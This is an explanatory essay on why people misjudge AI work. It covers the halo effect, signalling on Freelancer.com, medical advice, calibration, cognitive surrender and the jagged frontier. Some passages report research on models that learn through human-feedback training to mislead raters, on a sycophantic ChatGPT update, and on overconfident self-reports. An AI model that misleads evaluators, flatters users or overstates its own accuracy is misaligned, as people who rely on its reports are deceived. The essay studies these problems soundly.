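People may expect too much of AI because they know too little about it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) supports part of this explanation. Across seven studies, people and countries with less knowledge of AI were generally more willing to use it. Yet all 36 executives the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

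In five of the studies, researchers gave people a multiple-choice test about AI and measured their overall willingness to use it or their past use. The results correspond to modest negative correlations, between −0.07 and −0.32. Among 234 students, for example, those who got ten more of the 25 questions right scored about half a point lower on a five-point scale of willingness to use AI in written assignments. The correlation across 27 countries was much stronger, at about −0.60, but people in richer and better educated countries also tend to know more about AI. Adjusting for differences in human development reduced the estimated effect by 40%.

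Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense that AI is magical. People with low scores were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and they felt more awe. But they rated AI as less capable at tasks such as writing a news article or driving a car, and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. They were more willing to use AI even though they thought it less capable, so the finding does not explain why people expect machines to be accurate. The American Marketing Association's page on the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, warns that stressing AI's magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do, but these studies did not test that.

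The link between knowledge of AI and willingness to use it also depends on the task. In the last study, half of the participants considered work that seems to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other half considered related work that does not, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were more willing than those who knew more to have it write the editorial, but less willing to have it check facts. On average, participants still preferred AI more for fact-checking than for the editorial.

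All of this evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and did not try to change it. Careless answers could also explain some of the correlation. In one study, average use of AI tools was only about 1.8 on a scale from one to five, so anyone who ticked boxes at random would tend to look like an unusually heavy user and also do badly on the knowledge test. The researchers screened for inattention with simple questions, which probably caught only some of these people. The study of macular patients offers a little independent support, since those who were more aware of AI were slightly less keen to have it check results.

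### Speed as a sign of quality

People also judge work by how long it took, and they can interpret the same delay differently in a person and a machine. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two, people imagined having to predict students' academic success or a product's sales. They consulted either a colleague or an algorithm, and some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause".

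Participants thought a colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones (d = 0.25 for students and 0.15 for sales), but thought an algorithm's slow predictions were less accurate (d = −0.11 and −0.14). These effects are small. Participants also rated the algorithm as more accurate than the colleague overall, by 0.11 and 0.28. In another of the studies, which used sports predictions and offered real rewards, people relied more on an algorithm when it answered quickly.

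Efendić and colleagues argue that people take slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. Earlier research found that people think more highly of a painting when they believe the artist spent 18 hours on it rather than four. Effort is similarly reassuring in a human forecaster because forecasting seems hard for a person. It seems easy for an algorithm, so people see no reason why more effort would improve the answer.

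Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought both people and robots were more confident when they chose quickly, though the effect was somewhat stronger for robots. This need not contradict the finding about slow human forecasts, because a colleague who names a sales figure instantly may seem very sure of it but not seem to have thought about it enough.

Other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer slow machines. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) considered algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* reports a similar concern about today's AI models, that people may trust slower ones too much if they equate waiting with quality. This is consistent with Efendić and colleagues' theory, which implies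 that a delay should help when people think the task is hard for the machine. Deciding on parole or writing a market report may seem harder than projecting sales from a table.

A client would be suspicious if a freelancer delivered a 20-page report on Polish oat milk ten minutes after receiving the brief, because no person could have opened the sources in that time. The same client may find ten minutes normal, or even slow, for a model. But the model could have spent that time opening dozens of pages or retrying one that would not load. The client can find out which by looking at the pages it opened and checking a few of the report's prices against them.

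## Why does well-written text pass for competent work?

A client can usually judge the writing in a report within a minute, but checking its facts may take days, so the client may treat good writing as a sign that the facts are right. This shortcut is fairly sensible with a human author, because people who write clearly about a subject often understand it, but a language model can write just as clearly when its facts are wrong.

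### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described how army officers rated the men under them. The officers gave separate marks for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, but a man who did well on one usually did well on all. Thorndike thought the marks were far more closely correlated than the qualities themselves could be. Psychologists now call it the halo effect when one good quality raises people's judgement of unrelated ones.

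Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested the effect in a 1977 experiment. They showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

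If clients are like these students, asking them whether a report's style influenced them will not reveal much. But neither study was about writing or factual accuracy, so we need other evidence to know whether readers think the prices in a report on Polish oat milk are more accurate when the report is well written.

### Good writing as evidence of competence

A halo is sometimes accurate, because good qualities do sometimes go together. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an employer can learn about a quality they can't see. Able people find it easier to earn a degree, so a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. A signal works only if it is hard to send, and easier for people who have the quality.

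A freelancer's written proposal can work the same way. Writing a good one means reading the brief, understanding the problem and spending time on an answer, which is easier for someone who knows the subject. Suppose half of the analysts who apply for the oat milk job are competent, and 80% of the competent ones and 20% of the others send a clear proposal that addresses the owner's problem. Out of 100 applicants, 40 competent analysts and 10 others send a good proposal. So an applicant with a good proposal has an 80% chance of being competent, compared with 50% for all applicants.

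Now suppose that all the applicants use a language model, and that 95% of the competent analysts and 90% of the others send a good proposal. The chance that an applicant with a good proposal is competent falls to about 51%, so the owner learns almost nothing about competence from the proposals, even though they are better than before.

The same argument applies when the model writes the report. Twenty clear pages on the Polish market used to be evidence that somebody had spent days on the subject. A model can produce them in minutes, and can write as smoothly about a price it invented as about one it found on a supermarket's website. An owner used to human work may still take the smoothness as a sign of competence.

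### Freelancers' proposals before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the signalling argument on Freelancer.com, a website where clients post jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the specific job. They also had data on how long most freelancers took to apply after opening a job post. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

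| | Before ChatGPT's release | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the website's own AI writing tool) |
| Price cut that improved a freelancer's chances as much as a better proposal (by one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point on the proposal | +1.7 percentage points | About zero |

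Before ChatGPT's release, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more closely tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Clients could see the tailoring but not the time spent. After the release, time spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but the quality of the proposal no longer did. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

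Clients began to give tailored proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and less still when the website introduced its writing tool the following April. But they were still giving good proposals some weight in 2024, when Galdin and Silbert could find no link between proposals and results. This suggests that clients kept relying on proposals to some extent after these had stopped predicting results. The later data cover only 1,659 jobs, though, and clients may have hired some freelancers with weak proposals because of other strengths, which would hide a remaining link.

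Before ChatGPT, these clients paid more to freelancers who showed they had read and understood the job. Galdin and Silbert found no significant effect for a group of more general qualities that included correct English and a professional tone. Evidence of understanding the job was harder to fake than good style, but language models made it easy to fake as well.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would have happened in the earlier market if proposals had carried no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Clients lost almost nothing overall, because they paid less for the weaker work. These percentages are rough, because Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from the freelancers' prices and the time they spent on proposals, and nobody inspected the finished code.

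### Medical answers from a model and from doctors

Clients on Freelancer.com at least find out whether the code works, but someone who reads an answer to a medical question may never learn whether it was right. Shekar and colleagues (2024) studied such readers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, and *NEJM AI* later published the research.

*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in which researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online health forum and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, which the researchers then divided into high- and low-accuracy groups. In three experiments with 100 participants each, people tried to tell who had written the answers or rated their quality.

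Participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice, and sometimes more willing, although some of the inaccurate advice could have harmed them.

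As Hedrih points out, the doctors were volunteering on a forum and were probably not giving their most thorough answers. Readers may have preferred a model's two complete-looking paragraphs to a doctor's two correct sentences, so the study is weak evidence of how a model compares with a proper consultation. GPT-3 was also far less accurate than current models, so readers today should see fewer bad answers. But it is still worrying that readers rated the inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors' answers.

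Expert readers may be harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which people made diagnoses with AI help. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. If these figures are percentage points, such explanations would help laypeople overall as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

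### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can judge a model's accuracy from its writing. In their two main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions.

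The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer being right. Participants never saw this number. In the first experiment, they saw the explanation the model gave when simply asked for one. In the second, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure".

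The table shows calibration error and discrimination. To find the calibration error, the researchers grouped judgements by level of confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. For discrimination, 0.5 is again guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Model | The model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of explanations worded to match internal confidence |
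|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were badly overconfident about the two older models. Their calibration was much closer to the model's own for GPT-4o mini, although that model was also tested on a different kind of question. For all three models, readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well.

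The calibration errors probably exaggerate how much people overtrust models in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who was 80% confident in every answer would have been overconfident in the experiment and slightly underconfident on the full sample. The choice of questions does less to explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the hard questions gave them plenty of wrong answers to notice.

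Longer explanations made readers more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging them. Readers were most confident after long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less confident after short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident after a bare answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answers, a difference small enough to be chance. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

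Readers did respond to expressions of doubt. They were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and most confident when it began with "I am sure". The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence partly by seeing which worked best on the same data, so a new experiment might find a smaller improvement.

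The better-matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They knew little about the subjects and gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Similarly, an owner can doubt a model's figure for Polish oat milk sales without knowing a better one.

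Developers have since replaced all three models with more accurate ones. But expressions of doubt can help readers only if models use them, and Yona and colleagues found in 2026 that most leading models still rarely decline to answer factual questions.

### Following wrong answers

Misjudging an answer matters most when people act on it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

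In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. This overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answers on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so the fall was probably about twice as large on the puzzles where they did.

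Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, but it raised the share of puzzles they solved only from 46% to roughly 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%.

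A person who doesn't know the answer can also say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects this. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

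When nothing was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI available, they declined between 1% and 6%. The share of questions they answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Their confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

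Financial incentives made only a modest difference. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no change if they declined to answer. In the third study, people in these groups declined 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. Based on the group averages, someone without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI about 36 cents.

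Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know this. They may have had good experiences with other models, and three newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question, so it was not foolish to expect a useful answer. The fall in correct answers is harder to defend, since some participants must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

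Neither paper compared the AI with a human adviser. These experiments show that people follow fluent wrong answers from AI, but a friend who confidently described the turtle might have misled them just as much.

### Why models write so convincingly

One likely reason is that developers train models partly on human ratings. Raters choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts what people will like, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This rewards accuracy if the raters can check the facts, and otherwise rewards anything that makes an answer look accurate.

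Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two reports on oat milk. One gives an exact but invented average price, and the other explains that no reliable average exists. If the rater prefers the first report, and thousands of others make similar choices, a model trained on those choices learns to give exact figures.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers about long reading passages and solutions to programming problems. Training the models on human feedback made people more likely to accept the models' work but did not make it more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The models were small, and raters with more time or expertise might have rewarded better work.

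Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may have caused the overconfident explanations in their study, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. They suggest another cause may be that a model generates text piece by piece, so once it has stated an answer, it tends to continue with text that supports it. Both could be true, but the study did not test either.

A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so there is no human rater for good prose to fool, but no such check exists for advice on whether a small food company should enter the Polish market.

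### How people and models revise their confidence

An analyst who spends three days failing to find reliable Polish prices will remember it and, if honest, will mention it in the report. Models have been much worse than people at recognising that a task went badly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. Both the people and the models answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches.

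Both people and models tended to overestimate in advance how well they would do, but people partly corrected their estimates afterwards. Trent Cash, who led the study, gives the example of people who expect to get 18 questions right, get 15, and then estimate that they got 16. The models, if anything, became more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

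Some of the other models did better. ChatGPT identified about as many sketches as people did, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the rest. The researchers collected the data over two years, and newer models may judge their own performance more accurately.

These results seem to conflict with those of Steyvers and colleagues, who found that models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. The difference may be due to method. Steyvers and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities, whereas the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked the models how well they had done. A model may therefore contain useful information about which of its answers are doubtful without expressing it in words.

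Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author of the study, mentions other clues that people give, such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply. Contractors can hide these clues, and those who want more work have a reason to. But if the owner asks which prices in the report are least certain, the analyst can at least remember which ones were hard to find. Cash suggests also asking models how confident they are, because an admission of low confidence is a good reason to doubt the answer, although a confident reply is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

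## Why does success on a hard task mislead people about other tasks?

Clients can misjudge a language model even when they ignore style and judge only by results. When a contractor completes a difficult task, clients reasonably expect the same person to manage easier work in the same field. A model may complete the difficult task and then fail at a simple one. Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI, and it can lead to both overtrust and undertrust.

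### Why the inference works for people

Many tasks in a field draw on the same abilities. An analyst who can estimate the size of the Polish oat milk market from patchy trade figures can almost certainly convert a price from zlotys to euros. She had to learn the simpler skill first, and probably used it to make the estimate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much one success should change a forecast. Suppose a contractor is equally likely to be able or weak. An able contractor passes a hard test 60% of the time and a weak one 10%. An able contractor succeeds on 95% of easy jobs and a weak one on 60%. Before any test, the chance of success on an easy job is halfway between those last two rates, or about 78%.

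Now the contractor passes the hard test. Of 100 able contractors, 60 would pass, and of 100 weak ones, 10 would, so this contractor has a 60 in 70 (86%) chance of being able. The forecast for an easy job rises to 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 60%, or 90%. The same method gives the other forecasts in the table.

| What the client has seen | Chance that the contractor is able | Forecast for an easy job | Forecast for a hard job |
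|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 78% | 35% |
| Success on a hard job | 86% | 90% | 53% |
| Success on an easy job | 61% | 81% | 41% |
| Failure on a hard job | 31% | 71% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy job | 11% | 64% | 16% |

Success on a hard task raises people's expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task lowers them more than failure on a hard one. But if hard and easy success are unrelated in a model, its chance of succeeding at an easy job is still 78% after it succeeds at a hard one. A client who treats the model like a person will expect 90%, about 12 points too high. After the model fails at one easy job, the same client will expect it to succeed at hard jobs only 16% of the time, when the right figure is still 35%.

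People can also succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. A brilliant analyst may often miss deadlines. Clients can also misjudge what is easy for somebody else. A Polish analyst who makes basic mistakes in English may know the market better than any native speaker the company could hire.

### What people expect of a model at mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for human projection with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about one in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly everyone could solve.

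They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on individual problems, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Predicted success fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest for ChatGPT, and from 85% to 30% for a person. ChatGPT's actual results had almost no connection with how difficult the problems were for people, so participants expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

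Dreyfuss and Raux describe the strength of projection with a number, λ, between 0 and 1:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

If 80% of people fail a problem and the model fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 treats its difficulty as 50%. As problems got harder, predictions for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as predictions for people. This might be because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but some of the difference may come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than an awareness that different things are hard for them. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people produced nearly the same gentle slope.

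Participants also saw one real result and revised a prediction. Success on one of the hardest problems raised their prediction for ChatGPT by roughly 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. All the revised predictions were for hard problems, however, because predictions for easy ones were already close to 100%. Some participants may reasonably have treated success on one hard problem as a good guide to another. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether success on a hard task makes people overconfident about easy ones.

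### Choosing which tasks to delegate

Another experiment more closely resembles a client's decision. Participants assigned each of 60 math problems, half easy for people and half hard, to either a person or an AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each type. The AI solved 66% of both types, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones.

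| Who does the work | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones and AI the hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| AI does everything | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People do everything | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |

Over 20 problems, a person who gave everything to the AI would get about one fewer correct answer than with the best split, while a person who refused to use it would get about four fewer. Undertrust was therefore the more harmful mistake in this experiment, although the researchers had chosen the problems to encourage overtrust.

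Dreyfuss and Raux also varied the AI's presentation. One group saw "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers, and the other saw a "black box" that the instructions described neutrally. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. The share who found the best split was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

These groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the difference in full adoption amounts to about 11 people. In an earlier run with 309 participants, full adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best split was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants did not realise which problems were harder for people, so in the second run they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school". The neutral presentation also lowered expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in full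 adoption remained after they adjusted for this.

In theory, a firm might never discover the best split of work between people and AI. If managers believe in a single scale of ability and see AI beat people at one type of work, they will conclude that AI is more able and give it the other type too. If AI does worse than people at the first type, they will stop using it altogether. They will then get no new evidence about it, so they can stay wrong indefinitely. Real people seem less rigid, since even with Morgan more than half of the participants settled on the best split. But the participants had a great advantage over most clients, because they learned immediately after every task whether the answer was right.

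### Odd mistakes and ordinary ones

People judge a mistake partly by how strange it seems. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person could misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger.

Dreyfuss and Raux used real mistakes like these from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the parents saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the others saw odd ones. Separate groups of parents had rated the two sets as equally useless.

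The odd mistakes reduced trust 75% more than the understandable ones. When participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

An odd mistake would be a worse sign in a human adviser than it was in the chatbot Dewey. Dewey matched each question to one of a set of answers that people had already checked, and did not compose its own. Its measure of similarity differs from a human reader's, so a strange mismatch could come from the same process as an ordinary one. Users rated most of its answers as highly useful.

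Odd mistakes also have the advantage of being easy for the client to notice. No parent would buy a car seat based on advice about baby food. A report that confused oat milk with oatmeal would embarrass whoever wrote it, but the owner would catch that error sooner than a plausible price that was 20% too low.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test models on a fixed set of questions, but in practice people choose what to ask, partly based on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that this choice should count as part of a model's performance, so that its accuracy in use is its accuracy on the questions people decide to give it.

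In one thought experiment, two models can both do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user works out the weaker model's limits and gives it only arithmetic. After seeing the stronger model handle multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it cannot do.

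If the user has ten questions of each type, the weaker model answers ten and gets them all right. The stronger model answers 30 and gets 20 right, so its accuracy in use is only 67%, even though it can do more than the weaker model, including everything the weaker model can do. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A student who can check the answers would prefer the stronger model, but an engineer who can't check them, and whose bridge depends on every one, would be safer with the weaker model.

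To learn how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate, since knowing about a television comedy, for example, does not seem relevant to arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates.

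Some of the resulting expectations were badly wrong for Meta's Llama-2 70B. It followed the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. It also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy, but when given one person who had stabbed a man and another who had taken away a child's games, it failed to pick out which had done something clearly wrong.

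MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were much better at inferring performance on one task from performance on another when the answers came from a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) also found that people predicted other people's choices more accurately than AI's, though they assumed about equally strongly that both would choose as they themselves would.

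Vafa and colleagues used the judgements to train a small language model to imitate people's expectations, then compared those expectations with how eight models actually performed. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well the expectations matched its answers. When the scoring penalised trusting a wrong answer no more than doubting a right one, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When it penalised trusting a wrong answer 99 times as heavily, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

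They conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, but this result does not show that GPT-4 would cause more harm. With mistakes weighted so heavily, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and hardly at all on how many it gets wrong. A client could fail to anticipate a slightly larger share of GPT-4's mistakes and still suffer fewer mistakes than with a weaker model. The gap between the models' scores was also tiny, and it came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated expectations. The result is better evidence that people are bad at foreseeing any model's mistakes, since every model scored below 0.4 on this measure.

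### The consultants and the jagged frontier

A 2023 experiment showed that uneven performance can also mislead professionals doing realistic work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks about developing and launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and received quality ratings about 32% higher from graders. Consultants who scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the others.

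A brand strategy case produced the opposite result. The consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clues in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. The introduction may have made them more willing to rely on it.

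Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, and the user cannot tell from the output which side a task is on. The consultants were skilled at this sort of work, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain the mistakes. But the harmful result comes from a single case, and it does not show that they trusted GPT-4 on that case because it had impressed them on other tasks. The polished reasoning described in the previous section could have misled them on its own.

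Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that a good average can hide weakness on some tasks. Suppose a market report contains 80 descriptions of competitors' products and 20 currency conversions, and the model gets 95% of the descriptions right but only 60% of the conversions. Overall, the report is 88% accurate. A business owner who assumes 88% accuracy throughout will check the descriptions too much and the conversions too little.

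### Newer models

Projection matters less when a model rarely fails at anything the client asks. The experiments above used models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models can do many of the tasks those models failed. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 615 questions based on business cases. All three models scored 70% or less on only 43 of the questions (7%). The brand strategy case from 2023 may no longer be a good example of what a model cannot do.

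The models still performed unevenly in those business cases. They were close to perfect at self-contained explanation and mathematical analysis, but averaged 70.9% on identifying business opportunities. The hardest tasks combined open-ended advice with figures specific to the case. For the owner of the food company, a model may summarise the Polish market very well and still be a weaker guide to whether to enter it. One would expect roughly the same of a junior analyst, so in business work the frontier may be starting to look more familiar to people who manage staff.

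AI abilities are still uneven in ways that people may not expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that write code and create realistic images, yet can go off course after a simple error in a long project. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from the 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. That figure reflects the difficulty of controlling a body as well as the limits of language models. Still, someone who has watched AI solve advanced mathematics may be surprised that it cannot reliably tidy a kitchen.

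A model's success on one task can mislead people even about other tasks in the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success varied greatly between prediction tasks that used the same dataset, and that knowledge of the subject did not explain the variation. Using one customer survey, a model might be good at predicting who buys oat milk but bad at predicting who would pay more for an organic brand.

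A person or model can also be good at one skill and poor at a related one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared how well people and GPT-4o predicted advances in AI research from the same evidence. On yes-or-no questions, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%, barely better than chance. GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any event they recognised, but some may have vaguely remembered the result.

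### Why a model can skip the easy part

A person who can do a complicated calculation can normally do each of its steps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses an artificial task to show how this can be only partly true of a neural network, the kind of system behind language models. The network was given a series of boards, each of which determined five sums. Predicting what the next board would be like required the approximate size of the first sum and some information from earlier boards.

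The researchers found that a network trained to predict the next board learned the sums unevenly, which explained only some of its failures at prediction. Training rewarded good predictions, and the network could often make them without mastering the underlying arithmetic. The task was far simpler than anything a client would commission, but it shows one way a system could do well at a harder task before it is reliable at an easier one.

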